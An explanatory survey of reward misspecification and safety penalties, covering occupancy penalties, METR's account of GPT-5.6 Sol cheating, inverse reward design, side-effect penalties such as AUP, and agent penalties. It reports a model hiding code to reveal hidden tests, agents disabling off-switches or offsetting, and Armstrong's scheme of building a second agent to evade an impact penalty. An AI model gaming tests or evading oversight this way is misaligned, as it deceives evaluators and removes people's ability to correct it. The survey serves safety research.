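Small differences build up in the same way in a simpler case. Suppose that at every step a base policy has a 1% chance of taking an action that permanently leaves a safe state, and a new policy has a 2% chance. Their action probabilities differ by only one percentage point, but after 100 steps the base policy is still in the safe state 37% of the time and the new one 13%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee that a policy with a better penalised score also has a better true reward.

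Their method maximises

stated reward − λ × √χ²

Here χ² (chi-squared) is a measure of how much the two policies' occupancy measures differ, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends time in states that the base policy rarely visits. If a situation takes up 1% of the base policy's time and 10% of the new policy's, χ² is about 0.8. If the base policy's share is only 0.1% and the new policy's is still 10%, χ² is about 9.8. The theory sets λ at σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation and σ is how much the stated reward varies under the base policy, so the penalty can be smaller when the correlation is better.

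The true rewards below are medians over five training runs, each with the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. Traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Stated reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on changed actions (χ²) | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on changed states and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
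| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The insulin result strongly supports the argument about states. The penalty on actions prevented the disaster but did slightly worse than the base policy, while the penalty on occupancy achieved 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. In traffic the two penalties did almost equally well. The occupancy penalty discourages leaving familiar states even when doing so would help. In the epidemic it achieved only about 11% of the possible improvement, possibly because much better policies lead to situations that the base policy seldom reaches.

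A bigger problem is choosing λ. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best value by looking at the true reward, which designers usually can't do, and the formula needs a correlation that is equally hard to know. In their full results for traffic, a quarter of the best λ gave a median of −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as no penalty. A cautious designer could set λ to σ, the largest value the formula allows. That would have beaten the base policy in traffic (−1.85 thousand) and roughly matched it in the epidemic (−12.20), but in the insulin simulator it gave −113.3 thousand, well below the base policy. Under the theory this shouldn't happen, so the cause is probably the practical algorithm, which has to estimate χ² with a second neural network.

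Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more pessimistic approach, training the policy against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation, r, with the stated one. Across five simulators they report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which is partly to be expected because they optimise for the worst case. They also report higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations. Designers still have to assume a value for r.

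### When cheating blurs the measurement

Pan and colleagues used policies that were tiny by current standards, and they knew which were more capable because they had set the network sizes themselves. With large language models, exploits can make capability hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had this problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model working as a software agent.

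METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

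| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimate varies by a factor of more than 20 because a cheating attempt gives little evidence of whether the model could have done the task honestly. Discarding these attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that option isn't neutral. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

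GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found for any public model in its usual agent set-up. This is weak evidence that more capable systems exploit more, because METR notes that prompts and task wording also affect cheating, and it did not think the model was significantly beyond the state of the art. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. Capability alone probably doesn't explain the cheating, although the comparison is slightly circular, because the figure would be higher if cheating were not counted as failure.

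METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, and credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, which would have pressured the model to hide its intentions. If a future model cheated much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

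## Terrain the designer did not foresee

Pan and colleagues put the flaws into their rewards on purpose. A designer can also accidentally choose weights that work everywhere she tests them but fail somewhere she didn't foresee. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for a planner to detect this and act cautiously.

*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. She wants it to be quick and to keep off the grass where possible. Her weights produce good routes on every map she tries, but none of those maps contains lava, which the robot later encounters.

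### Why a literal planner crosses the lava

A literal planner uses the weights as written. If Alice's formula has a term for lava, she had no reason to think about its weight, because no value would have changed a route on her maps. If she left it at zero and gave each square of dirt a weight of 1, lava now has the lowest weight of any terrain on the map.

More realistically, the formula has no term for lava. The robot's perception system has to label every square as grass, dirt or target, and lava resembles none of them, so its label and its cost are arbitrary. If the system labels a lava square as a target, the planner sends the robot straight to it.

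*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes a similar ignorance in a general model by assuming that, given the true reward, the written reward is statistically independent of the environment in which the agent will run.

### Reading the weights as evidence

The remedy is to treat the weights a designer wrote as evidence about the weights the designer intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write weights that lead to behaviour that is good by the designers' true standards in the environment they have in mind. This assumption fits the trial-and-error tuning that Knox and colleagues found in the driving papers.

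The planner first solves the development map with the written weights and records φ, the amount of each terrain on the resulting route. For any candidate set of intended weights w, the cost of that route is w·φ (each weight times the amount of its terrain, added up). The probability of the candidate is then

P(w | written weights, development map) ∝ P(w) × exp(−β × w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's probability before the planner considers the evidence, and β is how good the designer is assumed to be at choosing weights. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the weights she could have written. (The original uses rewards, so it has no minus sign.)

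Suppose the development map has two routes, one of six dirt squares and one of four grass squares. Alice writes a cost of 1 for dirt, 3 for grass and 0 for lava, so the robot takes the dirt route. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that she had only two options, one leading to each route, that β is 0.5, and that four candidates start out equally likely.

| Intended cost of dirt, grass, lava | Dirt route | Grass route | exp(−β × dirt route) | After dividing by Z | Probability |
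|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0 | 6 | 12 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 1, 3, 50 | 6 | 12 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 1, 3, −50 | 6 | 12 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 15% |

The first three candidates tie because they differ only on lava. Alice wrote the first, but that is no evidence against the other two.

The last row shows why we need to divide by Z. If all terrain has zero cost, the dirt route has zero cost too, and the exponential is 20 times as large as in the other rows. But the grass route would also have zero cost, so a designer with these preferences had no reason to favour the dirt route. Dividing by Z removes the false advantage that the large exponential gives this row.

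Z is also the hard part of the calculation, because Alice could have written infinitely many sets of weights and the planner has to solve a planning problem to find the route each set produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of the weights she could have written, plans with each and adds up the results. The other sums over routes instead of weights, which amounts to pretending that Alice demonstrated the dirt route β times. This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward from behaviour.

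### Planning for the worst case

These probabilities alone don't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the new map offers a direct route, with two squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour of eight dirt squares. If the planner averages over the four candidates, the lava costs of 50 and −50 cancel out, so the direct route costs 1.7 and the detour 6.8. Minimising the expected cost is the same as planning with the average weights, so the uncertainty doesn't affect which route the planner chooses.

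Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample sets of weights from the distribution and choose the route with the lowest worst-case cost. The direct route's cost could be as high as 52, while the detour's is at most 8, so the robot takes the detour.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar example in which the reward is learned from demonstrations. One tile of a small grid has an unknown reward, with a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. A planner that uses the mean of the learned distribution crosses the tile, because crossing is worth 8.0 and turning away is worth 5.2. When the planner subtracts two standard deviations, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and the planner goes around.

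A worst-case planner can look for the worst weights once per route or separately at every step. Choosing them at every step is more cautious, and it proved substantially more robust in the 2017 work. This is probably because the sample then only has to include one bad weight for each terrain, rather than a single set of weights that is bad for all of them at once.

The planner also needs a common zero point for comparing scores under different weights. If standing still scores zero under every sampled set of weights, the robot moves only when moving is better under all of them. Using the average terrain on the development route as the zero point gave the best results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this worked because the test maps were similar to the development maps, and they expect the right choice to vary.

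### The Lavaland experiments

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a grid world. The development maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The paper measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square.

In the two simpler versions, the robot could recognise the relevant features directly. One version had a lava indicator whose weight the designer had never had to consider. The other had two terrain sensors that always agreed during development. On the test maps, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. A literal planner could head for the lava, depending on which sensor its weights relied on, while the cautious planner went to the target that both sensors recognised.

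In the two harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator and received only 50 numbers for each square. The intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer either fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples or trained a classifier and assigned reward weights to its labels.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the lava rates but don't give the exact numbers. They report that their planner reliably avoided the lava in the simple versions and did about as well with the linear formula. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because the classifier had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target. This is a significant weakness, since Alice's original robot also used a classifier. The experiments also had no human designers, and the weights in the simple versions were random, so the results don't test whether people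 make the kinds of mistakes the method assumes.

### Avoiding everything new

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case planner, which avoids lava because it is unfamiliar, would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. In a house with unfamiliar flooring in every doorway, a robot using this planner might never leave its room.

They expect the planner will need to ask the designer about cases it is unsure of. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a project described on a forum, takes a step towards this by updating the distribution over rewards as batches of test data come in. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the written reward itself. The method assumes optimism, roughly that the written reward doesn't undervalue good behaviour. In a grid world that broke this assumption, it still did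 better than other ways of repairing the reward.

Liu and colleagues also plan for the worst plausible reward, but they derive the plausible rewards from an assumed correlation rather than from the environment in which the designer wrote the weights.

More basically, the planner can only be uncertain about features it measures. Uncertainty about the household robot's weight on contacts, for example, can't make the rug-dragging plan look risky, because that plan involves no contacts. If the robot also measured how far the rug moved, and the rug never moved during development, a worst-case planner would avoid moving it. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that when terrain is described by its colour values, a weighted sum of red, green and blue probably can't express what the designer wants.

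### When the formula always leaves something out

Sometimes the designer knows the formula is incomplete but can't measure everything that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked what happens when a machine optimises such a formula indefinitely.

In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but limited resources prevent them from having unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The stated objective increases with some of the attributes and ignores the others, and the machine maximizes that objective.

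Suppose the true value is √x + √y, where x and y can't be negative and x + y can be at most 10. The designer states only x as the objective, and the world starts at (1, 1).

| Stage | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Budget used up | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Stated objective at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

At first there are spare resources, so a planner that doesn't waste them can raise x without reducing y, and the true value doubles. At (9, 1) the budget runs out, and every further gain in x reduces y. A small amount of y is worth three times as much as the same amount of x at that point, so the true value starts to fall while the stated value keeps rising.

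By the first theorem, if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could reduce a missing attribute a little further, spend the freed resources on one that the objective includes, and improve its score.

The second theorem concerns how far the true value can fall. Its main condition is compactness, which here means roughly that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, typically because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete objective can push the true value below any given level, provided that the minimum of a missing attribute is low enough.

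One example of the model is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimizing for only two of them gives a total of 14.1 if the others stop at zero. In the simulation, optimizing for any two attributes eventually made the true value lower than it was at the start.

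### Which assumptions matter

The square-root example ends at 3.16, below its peak but above its starting value of 2. So an incomplete objective doesn't always leave people worse off than doing nothing. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical analysis of the theorem, that a floor can prevent that loss.

If the true value is ln x + ln y, the outcome depends heavily on the floor for y. The start at (1, 1) has a value of 0. With a floor of 0.2, the planner ends with a value of 0.67, which is still a gain. With a floor of 0.01, it ends with −2.30, and the loss grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. A sum of square roots never falls below zero, so the square-root example illustrates the first theorem but not the unlimited losses of the second.

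Neth shows that compactness excludes any true value with a lower limit, an ordinary case in which optimising an incomplete objective can still do harm. He proposes instead that some attribute missing from the objective must be above its floor today, and that every possible world with that attribute at its floor must be worse than today's. This condition fails at (1, 1), since (10, 0) is better. It holds at (4, 4), where the true value is 4, so optimising x from there must end in a loss. The condition seems more useful to designers than compactness because it compares the result with what they already have.

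Diminishing returns matter too. If the true value were x + 2y and the designer stated only y, every unit moved from x to y would be a net gain, and the planner would reach the best outcome at (0, 10). The shared budget is just as important, because if x and y drew on separate resources, raising x would never require giving up y.

A reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, which accepted the paper, said the assumption that people always want more of every attribute was unjustified. The complaint is fair as a point about realism, but Neth notes that the first theorem requires only that the stated objective increase with the attributes it contains.

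Stating every attribute isn't enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies objectives that include everything people care about but trade the attributes off incorrectly. For any outcome that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another, some objective of this kind leads to it, however little people value it. In one example, a restaurant planner's objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the planner sacrifices satisfaction completely.

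The square-root example suggests that the size of a weight may matter less here than the shape of the formula. The objective 3√x + √y weights x three times too heavily and leads to (9, 1), which has a true value of 4. The objective 2x + y leads to (10, 0) because it has no diminishing returns.

Cross and colleagues also show that an objective can match the true values in most cases and still lead an optimiser to a very bad choice. In their example, a railway junction has four possible switch settings. The stated objective gives three of them their true values but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash, so a strong optimiser chooses it. They stress that these results prove that bad objectives exist, not that they are likely.

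*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument to economic growth. In its scenario, an advanced AI runs the economy to maximise one kind of consumption and cuts another, such as fresh water, to its minimum. If producing the first without the second takes a technology that doesn't exist yet, people are safe until someone or something discovers it. Similarly, a planner can't sacrifice y for x until it has an action that lets it get x without y.

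### Two remedies and their price

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to keep every missing attribute at its present level. In the example, y stays at 1 and the planner stops at (9, 1), so it gains everything available without a trade-off. It is hard, though, to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down. General penalties on changing the world are an attempt to do this.

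The other remedy is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the machine off. This alone guarantees very little, because a machine might destroy a huge amount of y for a tiny gain in x before anyone reacts. In that worst case, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine doesn't waste resources and moves slowly compared with its supervisors.

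The designer then sets the objective to whichever attributes currently add the most true value per unit of resources. At (9, 1) that is y, so she switches the objective from x to y. The true value rises until the planner reaches (5, 5), where x and y add equally and she should stop the planner. If she is late, it continues towards (0, 10), and the true value falls back towards 3.16.

With more attributes, the designer can combine the two remedies. At each step the designer states which attributes matter most and least, and the machine holds the rest constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges to the best possible outcome if returns don't increase and the constraint is well behaved.

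Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and that they used an incomplete objective only because they couldn't do so. He suggests a more modest approach: optimise until the true value starts falling, then stop and look for a better objective. In the example, this would stop the planner just after (9, 1). People would need to notice a decline without being able to measure the true value precisely, and the effects might take time to appear. The approach also wouldn't help with lava, because the first sign of a decline may be the loss of the robot.

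## Penalties for side effects and how a planner satisfies them

A designer who can't list everything that matters can instead add one penalty for changing the world. The household robot would then lose points for the displaced rug and the toppled chair, even if nobody had thought about rugs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

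task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is a state to compare against, d measures how far the current state deviates from it, and β is the penalty weight. A strict ban on irreversible changes would stop a robot from making an omelette, because it has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase instead of around it don't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

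An agent can satisfy a side-effect penalty and still defeat its purpose. If changing the penalty's weight would make the agent choose the intended plan, the weight is wrong. Otherwise, the problem lies in the baseline or the measure.

### Baselines and measures

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
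- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

They combine these with three measures of deviation. Two depend on reachability, R(x; y), which is γ^N if the quickest route from state x to state y takes N steps, and zero if there is no route. The discount γ is at most 1.

unreachability = 1 − R(current; baseline)

relative reachability = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

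attainable utility = average over a set of reward functions r of |V_r(baseline) − V_r(current)|

V_r(x) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from x under the reward function r. These reward functions needn't be related to the task. Breaking a vase makes the agent worse at every objective that involves the vase, so the damage can lower V_r even when r is chosen arbitrarily.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring change, not a standard of good performance. A result that deviates little from the baseline can still be bad, because a vase may be broken even if the agent does nothing.

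### Taking away the sushi

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't return to the starting state. With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalised for this loss, and it can avoid the penalty by taking the food away, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The agent earns the same task reward whether or not it interferes, so any positive penalty weight should favour interference. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with this baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Both measures scored close to 1 with either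 inaction baseline, since the customer also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

Unreachability passed the test even with the starting-state baseline, but only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did, so it couldn't affect what the agent chose.

### Putting the vase back

The inaction baseline creates the opposite problem. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no points for moving.

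Suppose the deviation is 1 on each step when the vase's state differs from its state in the inaction world, and 0 otherwise. An agent that saves the vase on step 3 and keeps it safe is penalized for 18 steps. If it collects the 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, it might be penalized for only four. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

| Plan | Total, inaction baseline | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 20 | Total, stepwise baseline | β = 10 |
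|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save it and keep it safe | 50 − 18β | 32 | −130 | −310 | 50 − β | 40 |
| Save it and put it back | 50 − 4β | 46 | 10 | −30 | 50 − 2β | 30 |

Under the inaction baseline, rescuing the vase and then putting it back scores higher than rescuing it and keeping it safe at every positive penalty weight β. This offsetting plan also scores higher than leaving the vase alone when β is below 12.5, so the agent chooses it for any β between 0 and 12.5. Above 12.5, the agent does nothing and the vase still breaks. At β = 0, the two rescue plans tie.

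The experiment supports this. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best by the designers' true standards, which the agent never saw. Even with that weight, discounted unreachability and relative reachability both scored 0 with the inaction baseline. The versions that reliably avoided offsetting had no discounting and counted only losses. Those versions don't penalize taking the vase off the belt, because it is reversible, so the agent has nothing to offset.

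The stepwise baseline removes the incentive by counting each action once, when it happens. If the rescue and the return each count as a deviation of 1, keeping the vase safe is the best plan at every weight between 0 and 50. The agent still does nothing if the weight is above 50, but the designers can now fix that by lowering the weight.

### What the stepwise baseline misses

A side-effect penalty can miss delayed damage if it only compares the states one step after acting and one step after doing nothing. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact on the next step, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing for one step wouldn't save it. The remedy is to simulate forward from both states, with the agent doing nothing in each simulation, and compare the outcomes.

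Doing nothing can also be a bad default. If a car is on a winding road and its controller does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee over the seats makes little difference compared with a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but they acknowledge that such defaults are hard to define without referring to the task.

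### One box or a hundred vases

Some loopholes remain under every baseline because they come from the measure. In a third gridworld, the agent has to push a box aside to reach its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still move it. Neither push is exactly reversible, since the agent ends up on the other side of the box.

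Suppose ten states were reachable before the push, ignoring discounting, and that pushing the box right rules out two while pushing it into the corner rules out six. Relative reachability gives deviations of 0.2 and 0.6. Unreachability gives 1 for both, as it would for breaking one vase or a hundred. Because these two penalties are equal and each move loses a point, the shorter route scores higher under unreachability whatever the penalty's weight. Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines, whereas relative reachability and attainable utility did nearly perfectly.

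Designers must also choose whether to penalise only losses of ability or gains as well. Suppose an agent predicts that people will shut it down unless it disables its off-switch. Disabling the switch leaves it able to do more than it could after a shutdown, so a penalty on losses doesn't discourage this. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. But penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

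*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes. This avoids discouraging improvements, but it probably does not solve the off-switch problem.

### Random goals in five gridworlds

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is the best-known method of this kind. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and maximise

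task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ(action) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could collect if it took the action now, and λ is the penalty weight. The division keeps the penalty on a similar scale across situations.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards and λ set to 0.67. Each world tested for one side effect, such as wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. In four of them, the agent could finish its task without causing the side effect. In the fifth, it could reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, so the best result was to leave the switch alone and the task unfinished. All the agents except the standard agent and the version without look-ahead were planners that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, so wrong predictions can't explain these planners'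 failures.

| Method | Baseline | Changes penalised | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | – | Wedged the crate, bumped the person, disabled the off-switch |
| AUP, starting state | Starting state | Gains and losses | Disabled the off-switch, stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person |
| AUP, inaction | Inaction | Gains and losses | Put the vase back |
| AUP, losses only | Stepwise | Losses | Disabled the off-switch |
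| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses | Disabled the off-switch, put the vase back |
| AUP without look-ahead | Stepwise | Gains and losses | Disabled the off-switch |
| Full AUP | Stepwise | Gains and losses | None |

The version without look-ahead failed because its penalty compared single steps. In a simplified case, Turner and colleagues use one auxiliary reward, which gives the agent 1 point for each step it stays switched on. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1 point. If the comparison were with actually being shut down, the penalty would be 250 points at the experiments' discount factor.

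The starting-state result is less settled, because in Krakovna and colleagues' version of the same world, the planner left the off-switch alone under every starting-state penalty they tested.

In a separate failure, the agent never finished when the weight λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and makes the fraction in the formula equal to 1, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. That is 0.33 when λ is 0.67, but −0.5 when λ is 1.5, which is worse than doing nothing.

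Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. This is sensible if the baseline and measure are sound. In the worked vase example, though, an agent under the inaction baseline would do nothing until the designer lowered β below 12.5, and would then start saving the vase and putting it back.

### SafeLife

The gridworlds had dozens of states and one side effect each. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Its task reward ignores the green cells, and the side-effect score measures how much their final pattern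 differs from the one that would have developed without the agent.

The agents here were trained policies, not planners. Turner and colleagues trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into one number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The network learned from 100,000 steps of random exploration, so nobody had to specify which cells mattered. They then compared AUP with PPO, a standard training algorithm, which used only the task reward.

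| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The first and last results are strong, but the second is weak, and in the third the agent gave up some reward. Turner and colleagues tuned the method only on the first task. The main comparison also tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. In a further test on the first task, with a new level in every episode, even the worst AUP setting had fewer side effects than PPO.

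They also tried a simple penalty on cells that differed from the starting state. In the three tasks without random new cells, it roughly matched or beat AUP on side effects but earned less reward. In the fourth, where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. The starting state is a reasonable baseline only when the agent causes most of the changes.

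AUP also became more cautious when the penalty's final weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher weights the agent stopped moving.

### Building a second agent

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. In the forum post *Appendix*, Stuart Armstrong, who had designed earlier impact penalties, argues that an agent could get around this measure by building a second agent.

In his example, a robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. Any robot that enters one of the alcoves along the corridor permanently gains the power to teleport. To keep the robot out of them, the designers use an auxiliary reward for standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. Moving closer to an alcove makes that reward easier to get, and moving away makes it harder, so both incur a penalty. If the penalty's weight is high enough, the robot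 zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from an alcove, and never enters one.

Now suppose the robot can build another robot from materials nearby. It stays two moves from an alcove while it works, so its attainable reward doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. Once the second robot is running, the first does nothing forever. Doing nothing matches the stepwise baseline, so the penalty stays at zero. The second robot walks into an alcove, teleports to the blue button and presses it. The plan is worthwhile if building the second robot takes at least three fewer turns than walking down the corridor.

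The inaction baseline makes this harder, because the second robot has to keep the first robot's attainable reward at its original level. Armstrong suggests the second robot could commit to teleporting the first to the red button in two turns on request, and then take the first robot apart. The first robot never makes the request, but the commitment keeps its measured ability constant.

A higher weight can't deter the planner from a plan that incurs no penalty. The stepwise baseline makes the plan easier, since doing nothing is never penalized, but the main fault is that the penalty measures the first robot's abilities when the designers care about what any robot does to the world.

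One commenter objected that building a robot capable of weakening its maker should incur a large penalty, unless the damage was reversible. Armstrong replied that the second robot can help or hinder the first just enough to keep the measurement steady. He also argued that a clever agent needs to find only one way of building a robot that doesn't register, even if most ways would. Another commenter accepted the problem and called it the main open challenge in measuring impact.

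Turner proposed using the task reward itself as the auxiliary reward, so that the agent is penalized for becoming better at its task. Armstrong replied that the first robot could avoid this penalty by programming the second to spend a turn restraining the first if it is finished on time, but to start work at once if it is finished a turn late. The attainable reward is then the same whether the first robot keeps building or pauses for a turn, so the penalty for continuing is zero. Turner's change also weakens the original protection, because breaking a vase is penalized only if the task needs the vase.

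*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes a version of AUP one of five ranked objectives and requires any agent that the system builds to obey shutdown commands too. This would help people stop such an agent, but it doesn't make AUP count what that agent does.

Armstrong's argument is a thought experiment, and the agents in the gridworlds and SafeLife could not build other agents. The argument seems most relevant to systems that can write and run programs.

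### Penalties for language-model agents

Side effects are common among current agents that use software tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The figure was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the requested goal.

Explicitly penalising a harm can reduce it. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do each other favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. An explicit penalty for this harm cut its rate among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less.

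*RLVP* (2026) penalises specific actions that a program can check. This cut destructive actions to a sixth of their level under training on outcomes alone, and the agent issued more productive commands. *RLVP* recommends penalising a concrete action instead of a lack of progress, and pairing the penalty with credit for a safe alternative that is hard to game. These penalties are easier to check than a general penalty for side effects, but designers have to know in advance which actions to forbid.

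Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's general form but replace its auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U(action) − λ × Σ|qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(baseline action)|

U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is, and qᵢ is overseer i's score. The weight λ adjusts the same way as the multiplier for crash limits. With a target of 10% violations and a step size of 0.1, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each step without one lowers it by 0.01.

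They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that involve moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, played the games and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations, and only violations beyond that minimum counted. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
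|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The 15% target cut violations by about 40% with no clear loss of reward. The 5% target lowered reward more, and the agent slightly missed it, probably because 100 steps were too few for the weight to settle. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations, so the results also depend on how that model classified them.

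This method removes much of the guesswork from choosing a weight, but it can't correct a mistake in the other two choices. Its guarantee assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that the overseers score every other action differently from it. If the most an agent can gain by leaving the baseline is B, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, a weight of B/κ is enough to prevent harm. With B at 5, that weight is 10 if κ is 0.5 and 100 if κ is 0.05. If the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, no weight is large enough.

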